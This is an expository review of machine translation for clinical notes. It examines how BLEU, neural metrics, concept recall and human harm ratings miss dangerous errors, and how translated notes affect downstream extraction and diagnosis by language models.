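| Word pieces | 34.50 | 7.26 | 30.19 |
| Words and characters | 34.70 | 11.06 | 31.36 |
| NOOV | 35.18 | 6.92 | 33.02 |

Without notes in its training data, NOOV scored lowest on notes despite its dictionaries. Adding sentence pairs from notes raised every system's score by at least 20 points, though the pairs made up less than 2% of the training data. Some of that gain may come from stock phrases, since the test sentences were from the same set of 57 summaries. Even so, knowing the rare words clearly helped much less than seeing how clinicians put sentences together. When Li and colleagues trained NOOV on MedlinePlus first and then on the notes, it scored 34.71. A Spanish-speaking doctor still gave it only 3.26 out of 5 for meaning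 and 2.84 for fluency, slightly more than the other two systems received.

Systems that build words from pieces, as most now do, have no "unknown" symbol, but they can invent words. Han and colleagues found "Vejícula" in a Spanish translation. It blends *vejiga* (bladder) and *vesícula* (a vesicle or the gallbladder), so the reader can't be sure which organ the writer meant. In the output of the system that had started without any Spanish, 4% of the tokens were Russian, though they were often correct translations into that language.

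Hospitals remove patients' names before they release notes for research, and this breaks sentences. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, a string of asterisks and the words "First name" and "last name" replace the subject of "returns for followup of his lymphoma". Both comparison systems made mistakes in this sentence. Li and colleagues call NOOV's version perfect, but both it and the professional translation pair a masculine noun with a feminine adjective, "historial interina". A hospital that translates its own records, with the names still in them, would not have this problem.

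NOOV also had trouble with agreement elsewhere. For "flu shot was provided to patient today", it wrote "suministrado", a masculine form, although *vacuna* ("vaccine") is feminine. It also wrote "al paciente", which makes the patient male. The professional translator made the same choice, though the English sentence doesn't indicate the patient's sex.

Translations of long sentences were worse. One long sentence in a discharge summary describes a woman admitted after several falls, whose doctors excluded an acute coronary syndrome (a sudden shortage of blood to the heart) with a normal heart tracing and four negative blood tests. It ends with "a CVA has been ruled out", where CVA means a stroke. NOOV's translation garbles the heart diagnosis and omits the falls, the blood tests and the stroke, so a Spanish-speaking doctor would not learn from it that the hospital had considered a stroke.

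## Measuring errors: translation scores and clinical harm

The Spanish translation that left out the stroke came from NOOV, which had a higher BLEU score on hospital notes than either of the systems its developers compared it with. BLEU, the most widely used translation score, only compares wording with a reference translation, usually one by a professional, so a doctor needs a different measurement to judge whether a translation could harm a patient.

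### How BLEU works

A program lists every sequence of one, two, three and four consecutive words in the translation and checks which of them also occur in the reference. For each length $n$, the share that do is the n-gram precision, $p_n$. BLEU combines the four precisions:

$$\text{BLEU} = 100 \times \text{BP} \times (p_1 \times p_2 \times p_3 \times p_4)^{1/4}$$

The brevity penalty, BP, is 1 if the translation is at least as long as the reference and $e^{1-r/c}$ otherwise, where $r$ and $c$ are the numbers of words in the reference and the translation. Without it, a system could get a high score by translating only the easy phrases.

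Suppose a program scores a 300-word note as one segment. The machine translation matches the reference except that, in the middle of the note, "denies chest pain" has become "reports chest pain".

| Length of sequence | Sequences in the translation | Sequences containing "reports" | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 word | 300 | 1 | 299/300 = 0.997 |
| 2 words | 299 | 2 | 297/299 = 0.993 |
| 3 words | 298 | 3 | 295/298 = 0.990 |
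| 4 words | 297 | 4 | 293/297 = 0.987 |

The product of the four precisions is about 0.967, and its fourth root is 0.992. The two texts are equally long, so no brevity penalty applies and the BLEU score is 99.2. A translation that turned "no fracture" into "fracture" by dropping one word would also score 99.2, because the brevity penalty cancels the gain from the slightly higher precisions.

Suppose another translation gets every fact right but uses ten harmless synonyms, such as "physician" for "doctor", spread through the note. Each synonym spoils as many sequences as "reports" did, and the score falls to 91.5. The dangerous translation therefore scores nearly eight BLEU points higher than the safe one.

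The same error lowers the score far more in a short text. When the program scores only the eight-word line "This morning patient denies chest pain or cough", changing "denies" to "reports" gives precisions of 7/8, 5/7, 3/6 and 1/5, and a BLEU score of 50. But a harmless change to the same word would also lower the score by 50 points, so scoring line by line doesn't solve the problem. A fragment like "Lungs clear" has no four-word sequences at all, so the formula doesn't work without an adjustment. Researchers usually add up the counts from the whole test set before dividing, and one reversed word then lowers the score even less than it did in the 300-word note.

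BLEU also penalises good translations that differ from the reference. Anyaegbuna, Perez Guerrero and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Method Validation of Large Language Model Medical Translation*, give the example of "Take medication twice daily" and "Take medicine two times each day", which mean the same but share only the word "take". They had GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2 translate 22 English patient leaflets into eight languages. The models' average BLEU scores, measured against professional translations, ranged from 36.0 to 39.4. The average for Chinese was only 15.5, which the researchers attribute to how BLEU handles Chinese script.

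The score also depends on where the reference came from. Seibold and colleagues compared 51 system configurations on German radiology reports, using as references the English texts that radiologists had made by correcting DeepL's output. GPT-5.1 scored highest, at 61.5, while the radiologists' versions scored 85.8 against one another. Part of that gap is because the radiologists all started from DeepL's wording and GPT-5.1 did not. In *Comparing Large Language Models and Traditional Machine Translation Tools* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), the agency that supplied the Arabic reference translations had used AI tools for the first draft. A high score on those texts may be partly due to a system's wording resembling that of the AI tools.

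### Scores that compare meaning

Newer scores use neural networks to compare meaning rather than exact wording. LaBSE, for example, turns each text into a vector and measures how close two vectors are, with 1 as the maximum. Anyaegbuna and colleagues had each model translate its own output back into English and compared the result with the original leaflet. Average scores ranged from 0.92 for Gemini 3 Pro to 0.99 for Claude Opus 4.5, and the researchers consider anything above 0.90 good preservation of meaning. They also warn that such scores may miss an invented dose or a reversed instruction, presumably because a single vector represents the whole text and changing one small word barely affects it.

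The four models' translations were also very similar to one another (0.946 on the same scale). Anyaegbuna and colleagues took this as evidence of accuracy, since a model that made systematic errors would stand out from the others. But this comparison would miss an error that all four models share, such as reading an abbreviation in its most common sense when the writer meant another.

A neural metric can give a high score to a translation that its readers couldn't use. In tests by Han and colleagues, one of the three systems mixed Russian words into its Spanish, yet it got the highest COMET score, 0.99, on a list of concept names, perhaps because the Russian words had the right meaning.

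Tests outside medicine have found similar weaknesses. *Omnilingual MT* (2026) reports that automatic scores mostly agree with human judgement, but that they don't always depend on the words people consider important and tend to be higher for literal translations. *Do Evaluation Metrics Detect Errors in Classical Chinese to English Translations?* (2026) describes a test with planted errors in which neural scores did much better than scores based on shared words. However, the neural scores were inconsistent at detecting omissions and substitutions that changed the meaning, which are the errors that do the most damage in a clinical note.

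Seibold and colleagues tested whether any automatic score could identify the translated radiology reports that needed an expert's attention. Eight radiologists had rated the same 30 reports from 1 (unusable) to 5 (excellent), and 18 had received a 1 or 2 from at least one of them. The researchers measured each method by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen report from those 18 as worse than a randomly chosen one from the other 12. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5. BLEU, three other translation scores and two language models used as judges had AUCs between 0.51 and 0.65, and none was significantly better than chance.

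The language models did better when the researchers counted only the eight reports that at least two radiologists had rated 1 or 2. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 0.79 and GPT-5.1 reached 0.77, while the conventional scores stayed at 0.64 or below. With so few reports, all these figures are rough. The radiologists' ratings were also an unreliable standard, since even the amount of text the radiologists had changed was a poor guide to which reports they had rated badly.

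### Counting the medical concepts that survive

Another approach checks whether the diagnoses, procedures and body parts are still present in the translation, regardless of wording. *Taming large lexicons* (Remy, De Jaeger and Demuynck, 2022) does this with a small sample of real notes from a Belgian hospital group. One sample note contains the line "Postoperatief eenmalig VKF", meaning that the patient had a single episode of atrial fibrillation (*voorkamerfibrillatie*, or VKF), an irregular heart rhythm, after surgery. If a system copies "VKF" into the English, the diagnosis is lost, but BLEU treats the error as one wrong word among many.

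A specialist first marked the medical concepts in the notes by hand. The researchers then translated the notes into English with four systems and ran MetaMap, a program that finds medical concepts in English text, on the translations. They measured recall, the share of the specialist's concepts that MetaMap found.

| System | BLEU | Concepts found |
|---|---|---|
| Remy and colleagues' model | 69.1 | 86% |
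| Google Translate | 64.3 | 82% |
| DeepL | 61.8 | 80% |
| Microsoft Translator | 58.5 | 69% |
| Remy and colleagues' model, trained without medical terminology | 56.6 | 79% |

The last two rows show how far the measures can diverge. Remy and colleagues trained their model partly on Dutch and English terms from SNOMED CT, a large medical terminology. Without those terms, its BLEU score was lower than Microsoft's, but MetaMap found ten percentage points more of the concepts in its output, so choosing between the two by BLEU would favor the one that loses more diagnoses. The researchers also compared the Dutch and English texts with a neural similarity score, but it was about 0.8 for every system, so it couldn't distinguish them.

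Concept recall favours a model trained on SNOMED CT, because MetaMap works best when a translation uses phrases from English medical terminologies such as SNOMED CT. Remy and colleagues report only recall, which doesn't count concepts that a system has added.

A plain count of concepts also misses errors in anything that isn't a concept. "Fracture" and "No fracture" contain the same concept, so a translation that reverses the finding gets full marks unless the program checks whether the finding is present or absent. Errors in numbers can go unnoticed too. When Remy and colleagues added film subtitles to their training data to get closer to the loose style of notes, the system began to convert metric values into imperial units. A patient's weight in the wrong unit would not change the number of concepts found.

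### Ratings by people

Han and colleagues had five evaluators with backgrounds in translation, linguistics and biomedical research score the Spanish case reports from their three systems. The evaluators used HOPE, which covers eight types of error and gives more penalty points to more severe ones. A score of 1 means the text needs no editing, and 0.8 means about a fifth of the work remains. Marian scored 0.80, NLLB 0.77 and the system with the Russian words 0.69. The best and worst systems were about 14% apart on HOPE but only about 6% apart on the average of two automatic scores.

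Han and colleagues concluded that automatic scores give "an illusion of measurement", but on the case reports BLEU ranked the three systems in the same order as the evaluators did. They criticized BLEU more strongly for misranking the systems on lists of terms and concepts, which the evaluators did not formally score. HOPE is also a weak measure of safety because it estimates how much editing a translation still needs, and an error that reverses the meaning, such as "reports" for "denies", can take only a second to fix.

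Experts can rate the same translation very differently. In Seibold and colleagues' study, eight radiologists, six of them still in training, rated translations. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.078, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Their corrected versions of the translations were much more alike, with an average BLEU of 83.0 between any two.

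The researchers conclude that corrections are a more reliable guide than marks. That is probably right, since several radiologists often corrected the same error. But the score of 83.0 overstates their agreement, because all eight started from the same English text, and two radiologists who changed nothing would have scored 100.

Raters may also have trouble judging safety separately from general quality. In *Large Language Model Translation of BI-RADS Breast Imaging Reports into Arabic* (Alarifi, Luo and colleagues, 2026), 50 radiologists rated Arabic versions of five breast imaging reports, produced for patients by GPT-5, Gemini and DeepSeek. Without knowing which model had written each version, they scored it from 1 to 5 in eight categories, including completeness, grammar and safety of wording. Gemini averaged 3.73, DeepSeek 3.54 and GPT-5 3.03, with the same order in every category.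 Scores in different categories were so closely correlated (above 0.90) that the safety score added almost no information to the others.

Alarifi and colleagues also checked for one dangerous error, confusing the left and right breast, by comparing every mention of either with the English original. They found no such errors in the 15 translations, including those by GPT-5, which had received low ratings. A poor rating therefore does not necessarily mean that a translation contains dangerous errors. Five reports are too few to show how often such errors occur.

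### Discharge instructions in four languages

A severity scale works better when it describes what each score means and the raters practise on the same examples first. Martos, Fields and colleagues (2025) did both in *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions*. They took 34 sets of instructions, from 76 to 1,177 words long, that Seattle Children's Hospital gave to families between May 2023 and May 2024. Professional translators and Microsoft's Azure AI Translator, a neural machine translation system, each translated all of them into Spanish, Simplified Chinese, Vietnamese and Somali.

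The hospital had also tried a general language model, but its language staff preferred the NMT system after a trial with two sets of instructions per language, and its informatics leaders worried that a language model would invent things. The researchers tried to improve the NMT system with the hospital's own translated documents, 1,917 of them in Spanish. Bilingual staff judged that this helped only in Vietnamese, so the study used the standard system for the other languages. Microsoft didn't offer this customization for Somali.

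The researchers divided the instructions into 148 sections of roughly 30 to 80 words. For each language, two professional translators who had not worked on the texts scored the translations. They saw the English and one translation at a time, without being told who or what had produced it, and the same person scored both translations of a section. They gave separate marks for fluency, adequacy (accuracy and completeness), meaning and severity of errors. If they were unsure whether an error mattered clinically, two paediatricians decided.

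| Severity score | Expected effect | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harms the patient | An instruction to check the position of a nasogastric tube, which carries food through the nose to the stomach, became one about a "test tube" |
| 2 | Impairs care | After surgery, "changes in sensation" became "changes in poetry" |
| 3 | Delays care | "Limping", a reason to call the heart doctor, became unintelligible |
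| 4 | Unclear effect | "Lethargy" became "excessive sleeping" |
| 5 | No effect | "On-call" disappeared from the description of a doctor to phone |

Martos and colleagues counted scores of 1 to 3 as clinically impactful. Another error with a score of 1 came from an English plan that told the family that a child who feels unwell, in the "yellow zone", should take the rescue medicine and the regular medicines. The translation kept the line about feeling unwell but left out the medicines. A parent who read only the translation would see nothing wrong with the remaining sentence.

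| Language | Sections with a clinically impactful error: machine | Sections: professional | Whole instructions with at least one: machine | Whole instructions: professional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 7% | 7% | 24% | 12% |
| Chinese | 52% | 20% | 88% | 59% |
| Vietnamese | 41% | 14% | 82% | 38% |
| Somali | 92% | 13% | 97% | 32% |

In Spanish, the machine and the professionals each made clinically impactful errors in 10 of the 148 sections. The machine's errors affected eight families' instructions, while the professionals' affected four. This difference matters to families because each family reads a whole document, but it could easily be chance. The machine's Spanish was clearly less fluent than the professionals' (3.82 against 4.20), but its severity scores were almost identical (4.66 against 4.69), so lower fluency did not indicate more dangerous translations.

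The professionals' rates are surprisingly high, which shows why a study of machine translation needs a human comparison. Without one, a reader might have compared the machine's 52% in Chinese with zero instead of the professionals' 20%. The gap between machine and professional within one language is reliable, but comparisons between languages are weaker because different people scored each language and some were probably stricter. The scorers may also have recognised the machine's style, which would make their judgements less blind than intended.

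The texts were instructions for families. Of the 34 sets, 27 (79%) consisted entirely of templated phrases and six were entirely free text. Hospitals write templates in full sentences for people without medical training, so they contain few of the abbreviations, fragments and typing errors common in notes between clinicians. The Spanish result is therefore weak evidence that the same system could translate a ward note safely. The poor results in the other three languages are more worrying, because a terse note would probably be even harder to translate.

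### Language models rated for harm

More recent studies have tested general language models on instructions for patients. Carreras Tartak, Brewster and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Spanish Translations of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*, used Claude Sonnet 3.5 to translate 100 real free-text instructions from a Boston emergency department. Free text can contain typing and dictation errors, so it is a harder test than templates. Two Spanish-speaking physicians and two certified interpreters scored the translations, which averaged 5.0 out of 5 for severity.

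The raters gave only one translation a mark of 3 or lower, which required a review. One rater had objected to *conmoción cerebral* for "concussion", but the review found the translation acceptable. The study had no professional translations for comparison, and Spanish is the language in which the older Azure system had also done well.

In *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*, Wu, Mackey and colleagues (2026) tested how well the September 2024 versions of ChatGPT-4, Microsoft Copilot and Google Translate translated into less common languages (Albanian, Brazilian Portuguese and Vietnamese). The tools translated four short sets of instructions that an emergency physician wrote, based on real ones. The researchers gave abbreviations their own safety score, from 0 (dangerous) to 2 (accurate).

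Copilot and Google Translate each produced potentially harmful translations of two sets of instructions in Albanian and one in Portuguese, because of how they translated abbreviations and explained the diagnosis. ChatGPT-4 produced none. The professional translators who scored the translations counted an abbreviation as harmful if the system mistranslated it or left it unexplained. An abbreviation that a doctor would look up can leave a patient unable to act on the instructions. The study used only four texts and one translator per language, so it provides little evidence about which tool is safest.

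Harm ratings for terse text between clinicians are much harder to find. Li, Zhou and colleagues tested similar text but did not rate harm. A palliative care specialist wrote two fictional documents, a plain summary for a patient with dementia and a letter full of abbreviations and jargon to another clinician about a patient with advanced leukaemia. GPT-4o, two open language models and three translation services translated both. In Chinese, BLEU scores were 42 to 52 on the summary and 24 to 27 on the letter. In Vietnamese, the letter scored only slightly lower than the summary for most systems, and in Arabic it scored higher for some.

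The drop in Chinese fits the idea that clinicians' shorthand is harder to translate, but the two documents could differ in other ways that affect the score, and nobody rated the translations for harm. A BLEU score could be low because the systems misread abbreviations, or because they spelled out abbreviations that the human translator kept.

Kim and colleagues used real notes, but they counted an error in the translated Korean interviews as harmful only if it could change the diagnostic impression. An error that only delayed care would also have counted on Martos and colleagues' scale. The number of errors varied widely between notes. Notes on anxiety disorders averaged 2.69 errors per 250 words, with a standard deviation of 3.84, so a few of them must have had many more errors than the rest.

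## When medical AI reads translated notes

Besides counting translation errors in their Korean interviews, Kim and colleagues had the same small model pick out the five most important diagnostic clues in each translated note and name the most likely diagnosis. In one note the model had translated "mother" as "grandmother", and a grandmother then appeared among the clues. Anyone who could read the Korean would have caught the mistake, but the model chose the clues from the English alone, which showed no sign of an error.

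### How an error gets into the record

A downstream tool is any software that takes the translated note as input. Many such tools extract facts from text, usually in three steps, and a translation error can cause mistakes at each one. The tool first marks the phrases that name a disease, drug or procedure. It then links each phrase to an entry in a terminology such as UMLS, where "echocardiography" has the code C0013516. Last, it assigns attributes, such as whether a finding is present or absent, certain or suspected, and about the patient or a relative. A language model may do all three at once by filling in a form, but it has to get the same things right.

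| Effect on the finding | In the note | In the translation | What an English tool would record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed | French "MFIU", the death of a fetus in the womb | "MFIU" | Nothing |
| Replaced by another | German "Mehrsklerosierung", increased hardening, typically of bone | "multiple sclerosis" | A chronic disease of the nervous system |
| Given a wrong attribute | Korean for "mother" | "grandmother" | The right fact about the wrong relative |

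In *Impact of Translation on Biomedical Information Extraction* (Gérardin, Xiong and colleagues, 2024), a translation system copied the French abbreviation MFIU (*mort fœtale in utero*, or fetal death in the womb) into English unchanged. If the tool that reads the translation has no entry for MFIU, the fetal death will be missing from the patient's data. A researcher using those data will undercount fetal deaths, and a program that estimates the risks of the woman's next pregnancy will leave out one of the most important facts in her history.

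If translation loses a finding, nobody is likely to notice the empty field in the patient's form, because empty fields are normal. *Toward Automatic Filling of Case Report Forms* (2026) describes a form with 134 items for emergency patients, where the correct entry is "unknown" whenever the note gives too little evidence. Zabolotnii (2026), in *LLM StructCore*, found that the median note supplied only about 12 of the 134 items, which leaves about 120 correctly marked "unknown".

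The translator's doubt disappears as well. A translation system computes probabilities for rival translations but normally outputs only the winner. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that it gives "hypertension" a probability of 0.55 and "heart sound" 0.45 as translations of the German "HT". A tool then has to decide whether the patient has hypertension. It gives that answer a probability of 0.98 if the text contains the word "hypertension" and 0.02 if the text mentions a heart sound instead. An estimate that kept the doubt would add up both possibilities:

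$$p(z \mid x) = \sum_{y} p(z \mid y)\, p(y \mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the note, $y$ runs over the possible translations and $z$ is the answer "has hypertension". The sum is 0.55 × 0.98 + 0.45 × 0.02 = 0.548, little better than a coin toss. The tool has only one translation, so it reports 0.98. If the hospital has a person review only answers below 0.9, this one enters the record unchecked.

### Translated French notes and English tools

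Gérardin and colleagues wanted to know whether a French hospital could translate its notes and use English tools instead of building French ones. They annotated disorders, drugs and chemicals, procedures, and devices in 42 real hospital reports from Paris, and kept eight for testing. For each test report, they compared the set of UMLS codes that a system produced with the annotated set.

The French system used a phrase-finding program trained on French documents, followed by a model that linked the phrases to UMLS. The two English systems first translated the notes with OPUS-MT, a small translation model that the researchers had trained further on PubMed abstracts and their translations. The extra training raised its BLEU score on such abstracts from 31 to 51, above Google Translate's 42. Confidentiality rules also prevented the researchers from sending the hospital notes to Google. One English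 system then applied the same kind of phrase-finding program, trained on American hospital notes. The other used MedCAT, a ready-made English tool.

| System | Precision on notes | Recall on notes | F1 on notes | F1 on drug leaflets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French throughout | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.61 |
| Translation, then the trained English program | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.45 |
| Translation, then MedCAT | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.49 |

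Recall fell the most, from 53% of the annotated concepts for the French system to 38% for the English systems, so the most common added error was a missed finding. Literal translation caused some of these misses. *Lupus érythémateux disséminé* became "dispersed lupus erythematous" where English-speaking doctors say "systemic lupus erythematosus", and the crackling sounds that a doctor hears through a stethoscope became "crepitant" instead of "crackles". An English-speaking doctor could guess what both mean, but a tool that depends on the usual English wording often cannot recognize them.

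Gérardin and colleagues conclude that translation was the weak link, because the phrase-finding programs did about equally well in the two languages (an F1 of 0.72 on French notes and 0.77 on English ones). But the 0.77 comes from real American notes. In the actual comparison, the English program was trained on American notes and tested on translated notes from a Paris hospital, while the French program was trained on reports from the same collection as the test. The researchers acknowledge that this mismatch hurt their first English system, which missed drug names more often. The gap was also about as large on drug leaflets, which are edited prose without ward shorthand, as on the notes (0.12 to 0.16, against 0.12 to 0.13). Terse style therefore can't be the main explanation, though eight leaflets and eight notes are a very small test.

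*Extracting patient lifestyle characteristics from Dutch clinical text with BERT models* gives another reason to blame the mismatch for part of the gap. In the study, researchers trained English models further on translated Dutch notes before testing them on such notes. ClinicalBERT, which had already been trained on more than two million English notes, then performed about as well as a Dutch medical model and better than two general Dutch ones. Further training on translated text can adapt a model to the translator's typical wording.

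Counting mismatches with a reference translation also overstates the errors. In *Impact of translation on named-entity recognition in radiology texts*, Campos, Pedro and Couto (2017) used a program to find radiology terms in human and machine translations of 51 Portuguese articles. The terms found in translations from an older version of Google Translate agreed with those from the human translations at an F1 of about 0.86. Only 22% of the 86 mismatches they examined came from a wrong translation. In one harmless case, one translation had "pulmonary parenchyma" and the other had "lung parenchyma", and the program found the term "lung" in only one of them.

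The French scores have a similar problem. A physician checked 100 errors made by the better of two linking models and found that in 24 of them, the model's term and the expected term were synonyms with different UMLS codes. "Cardiac ultrasound", for example, has a different code from "echocardiography". This lowers the scores of all three systems. The scoring also ignored negation because some of the training data had no labels for it, so a system lost no points for reversing a finding.

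### A Dutch term with no English equivalent

A language model that fills in a form doesn't need the exact wording of a terminology, so it should cope better with odd translations. Mouheb, Pomp and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Automatic Extraction of Structured Information from Brain MRI Reports* with 947 Dutch reports from a memory clinic in Rotterdam. Medical students had recorded 30 items from each report. The researchers had the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, an open model from July 2024, fill in the same items from the original Dutch, from Llama's own English translation and from a translation by OPUS-MT.

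They scored most items by balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy for each possible answer, so that a rare "present" counts as much as a common "not mentioned". The table shows a selection, in per cent.

| Item | Dutch original | Llama's translation | OPUS-MT's translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fazekas score (damage to the white matter) | 94 | 94 | 78 |
| Microbleeds | 93 | 94 | 64 |
| Any infarct (tissue killed by a blocked vessel) | 82 | 81 | 66 |
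| Infarcts in the cerebellum | 69 | 68 | 61 |
| Splinter infarcts | 66 | 37 | 55 |
| Number of lacunes (small, deep infarcts), exact count | 69 | 75 | 54 |

Llama did about as well on its own translations as on the Dutch originals, except for one item. Dutch radiologists use *splinterinfarcten* for small, streak-like infarcts, often in the cortex of the cerebellum. The English literature has no direct equivalent, and Llama often translated the word as "small infarct". That phrase is reasonable English and did not harm results for the item "any infarct", but it leaves out the shape, so the model could no longer identify which patients had splinter infarcts. Llama scored 37% on that item, while a program that always gave the same one of the three possible answers (present, absent, not mentioned) would score 33%.

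When Mouheb and colleagues added a one-line instruction to translate the term as "splinter infarct", accuracy returned to 65% and did not fall on the other items. They could write that instruction only because they had the students' answers to compare with. A hospital that translated its archive without such a check would have found a plausible number of infarcts but hardly any splinter infarcts.

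Overall translation quality did not predict this error. One of the researchers rated translations of 50 reports and judged 94% of Llama's good, against 26% of OPUS-MT's, which were often incomplete and contained mistranslated medical terms. A single rater is weak evidence, but the extraction scores agree with the ratings almost everywhere. On splinter infarcts, however, OPUS-MT's translations scored 55%, well above Llama's. Llama is therefore the better choice overall, but using it would lose more of these findings.

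Even on the Dutch originals, the model's 66% was well below human performance. Two students who independently annotated the same 100 reports scored 83% and 95% on splinter infarcts. The researchers raised the model's score to 86% by putting three similar Dutch reports and their completed forms in the prompt. The same change raised its accuracy on the number of infarcts from 66% to 81%. They did not try the examples with translated reports, so results on those might have improved as much.

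Most of the remaining mistakes with the examples were confusions between "absent" and "not mentioned". Treating the two as one answer raised balanced accuracy by up to 14 points on items that reports seldom mention. The difference hardly matters for some purposes, but it matters when studying how common splinter infarcts are, because a radiologist who didn't mention them may not have looked for them.

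### Sex, age and drug names in Polish summaries

Translation into English can also remove facts that better medical terminology would not restore. Tworek and colleagues had two small open models extract facts from Polish summaries, where the grammar marks a child's sex, and from the English translations. The scores below are averages over the three doctors who wrote the summaries.

| Item | Llama 3 8B, Polish | Llama 3 8B, English | Gemma 7B, Polish | Gemma 7B, English |
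|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| Drug names | 0.858 | 0.887 | 0.609 | 0.740 |

A fall from 0.98 to 0.94 triples the errors. Among 1,679 children, Llama would get the sex of about 34 wrong from the Polish notes and about 100 wrong from the English translations. A simple program that used Polish word endings and no language model got more than 98% right for every doctor. Sex matters in these records because the risk of some allergies differs between boys and girls.

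The drug score measures both whether the model lists the right number of drugs and whether it finds the right ones. Both models scored higher on it after translation, and the weaker one improved much more. Language made no consistent difference for descriptions of skin problems.

The results on age are harder to interpret. For one doctor's summaries, both models got the exact age right more often from the English than from the Polish, yet Llama's average error rose from 0.216 years in Polish to 3.367 years in English. A few very large errors could explain this, but when Tworek and colleagues rounded all ages to whole years, Llama did about equally well in the two languages, which doesn't fit an average error of more than three years. The way the doctors wrote months makes an increase in error plausible, but the 3.367 figure deserves little weight.

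### The same notes in Italian and English

The French comparison changed both the tool and the language. A 2026 shared task, in which research teams compete on the same data, allows a cleaner test. The notes describe patients with shortness of breath at San Giovanni Bosco hospital in Turin, and the task is to fill in the 134-item form. Teams could work from the Italian notes or from English versions, which CL4Health, the workshop behind the task, says were machine-translated from the Italian.

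In Zabolotnii's system, a large language model, Mistral Large 3, condenses the note under nine headings, such as symptoms and medications, and a program with fixed rules then uses the result to fill in the form. On 80 notes, the system had an F1 of 0.6905 on the Italian versions and 0.6543 on the English. It used slightly newer rules for Italian, but the old rules gave 0.6900 on the Italian notes, so the rules don't explain the difference. The form's labels are in English, which, if anything, should have favoured the English notes.

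By the paper's counts, the system found about 72% of the items in the Italian notes and about 65% in the English translations, while the share of its entries that were correct was almost the same (57% and 58%). The difference came mainly from missed findings, as with the French notes.

Zabolotnii offers two explanations. The Italian notes have a more structured, formulaic style than their translations, and some Italian terms correspond more directly to the form, as *dispnea* does to "presence of dyspnea". If the first explanation is right, the translator removed fixed phrasing that helps software. The Italian notes also caused errors of their own, with 13 false reports of chest pain, perhaps because doctors in Italy use *dolore toracico* more broadly.

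On a smaller set of ten notes, with an Anthropic model in the first stage, the Italian scored 0.90 and the English 0.81. The difference is in the same direction, but ten notes are too few to prove much. Sommer, Till and Matthes (2026), in *sebis at CRF Filling 2026*, report that Italian entries in the competition also scored higher on average than English ones, although the best entry, which scored 0.68, used the English. Different teams entered in different languages, so the averages are weaker evidence than Zabolotnii's paired test. Sommer and colleagues worked only on the English notes and warn that traces of the translation may have skewed the results.

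### Translating first or reading the original

The case for translating first rests on how developers build language tools. Most models learn mainly from English, and English has far more ready-made medical software. Gérardin and colleagues note that UMLS contains at least ten times as many English terms as French ones. The case for reading the original is that every translation can lose something. Whether to translate depends on the sizes of the two effects. Let $A_{\text{en}}$ be a tool's accuracy on a perfect English version of the notes, $A_{\text{src}}$ its accuracy on the originals, and $L$ the accuracy lost through translation errors. Translating first pays when

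$$L < A_{\text{en}} - A_{\text{src}}$$

A translation made from a note alone can't contain more information about the patient than the note does. If $z$ is a fact about the patient, $x$ the note and $y$ the translation, the data-processing inequality gives $I(z;y) \le I(z;x)$, where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. Translation can lose facts, but it can also make those that remain easier for a weak model to find. Both effects appear in the Polish results, where translation lost the children's sex but made the names of their drugs easier to recognise.

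Kim and colleagues used a model that handled Korean poorly and was small enough to run on an ordinary processor. Choosing among schizophrenia, bipolar disorder, depression and anxiety disorder, it named the right diagnosis first for 59% of the 200 patients when it worked from the Korean notes and for 74.5% when it worked from its own English translations. Of the clues it gave, 30.2% had no basis in the note when it worked from the Korean, compared with 13.4% from the English.

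From the Korean notes, the model was biased toward bipolar disorder, giving it as the first choice for 24 of the 50 patients with depression and 29 of the 50 with anxiety. From the English, it made these errors for only 3 and 6 patients. When Kim and colleagues also accepted the model's second choice, English no longer had an advantage (90% from the Korean and 89.5% from the English), so English mainly helped the model rank the diagnoses.

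Stronger models have less to gain from translation into English. In *Prompting language influences diagnostic reasoning and accuracy of large language models*, Bazoge, Corvellec and colleagues (2026) gave five models 180 short case descriptions in French and English, and two doctors scored the answers on an 18-point scale. Four models did better in English, by 0.37 to 0.91 points (2% to 5% of the scale), while OpenAI's o3 showed no overall difference. *Language-Specific Differences in Large Language Model Diagnostic Reasoning*, a similar test in Polish, also found that the effect depended strongly on the model. It suggests that translating first may be worth testing for models that do much better in English.

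In *Benchmarking and Adapting LLMs for English–Swedish Medical Question Answering*, Molavi, Su and colleagues (2026) gave models the same exam questions in English and Swedish. Smaller models scored up to 12.4 percentage points lower in Swedish when they answered at once, but no model scored more than 2.7 points lower when it wrote out its reasoning first. A hospital that runs a small model on its own computers could close much of the gap by having it reason before answering, without translating anything.

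Case descriptions and exam questions are written in full sentences, so these studies measure the advantage of English but little of what translation loses from a real note. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Bilingual Benchmark for Evaluating Diagnostic Performance of Multimodal Large Language Models*, tested the two effects together on real records. They used DeepSeek-V3 to translate the clinical histories of 360 radiology patients at a Chinese hospital into English. Ten models each proposed five ranked diagnoses per patient. Each diagnosis received up to 3 points for completeness, multiplied by a weight that fell from 1.0 for first place to 0.2 for fifth, and the model's score for that patient was the highest of the five results. For example, a complete diagnosis in second place received 3 × 0.8 = 2.4.

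All ten models scored lower on the translations, nine of them significantly. o3's score fell by about a third, from 0.59 to 0.40. The score of MedGemma, a small Google model trained further on English medical text, also fell by 0.19. Wu and colleagues think the scores fell most likely because the translation diluted or altered medical terms and contextual cues, though they don't report which words were affected. The models diagnosed poorly from the history alone in both languages, but the comparison is still sound because each model was given the same 360 patients in both.

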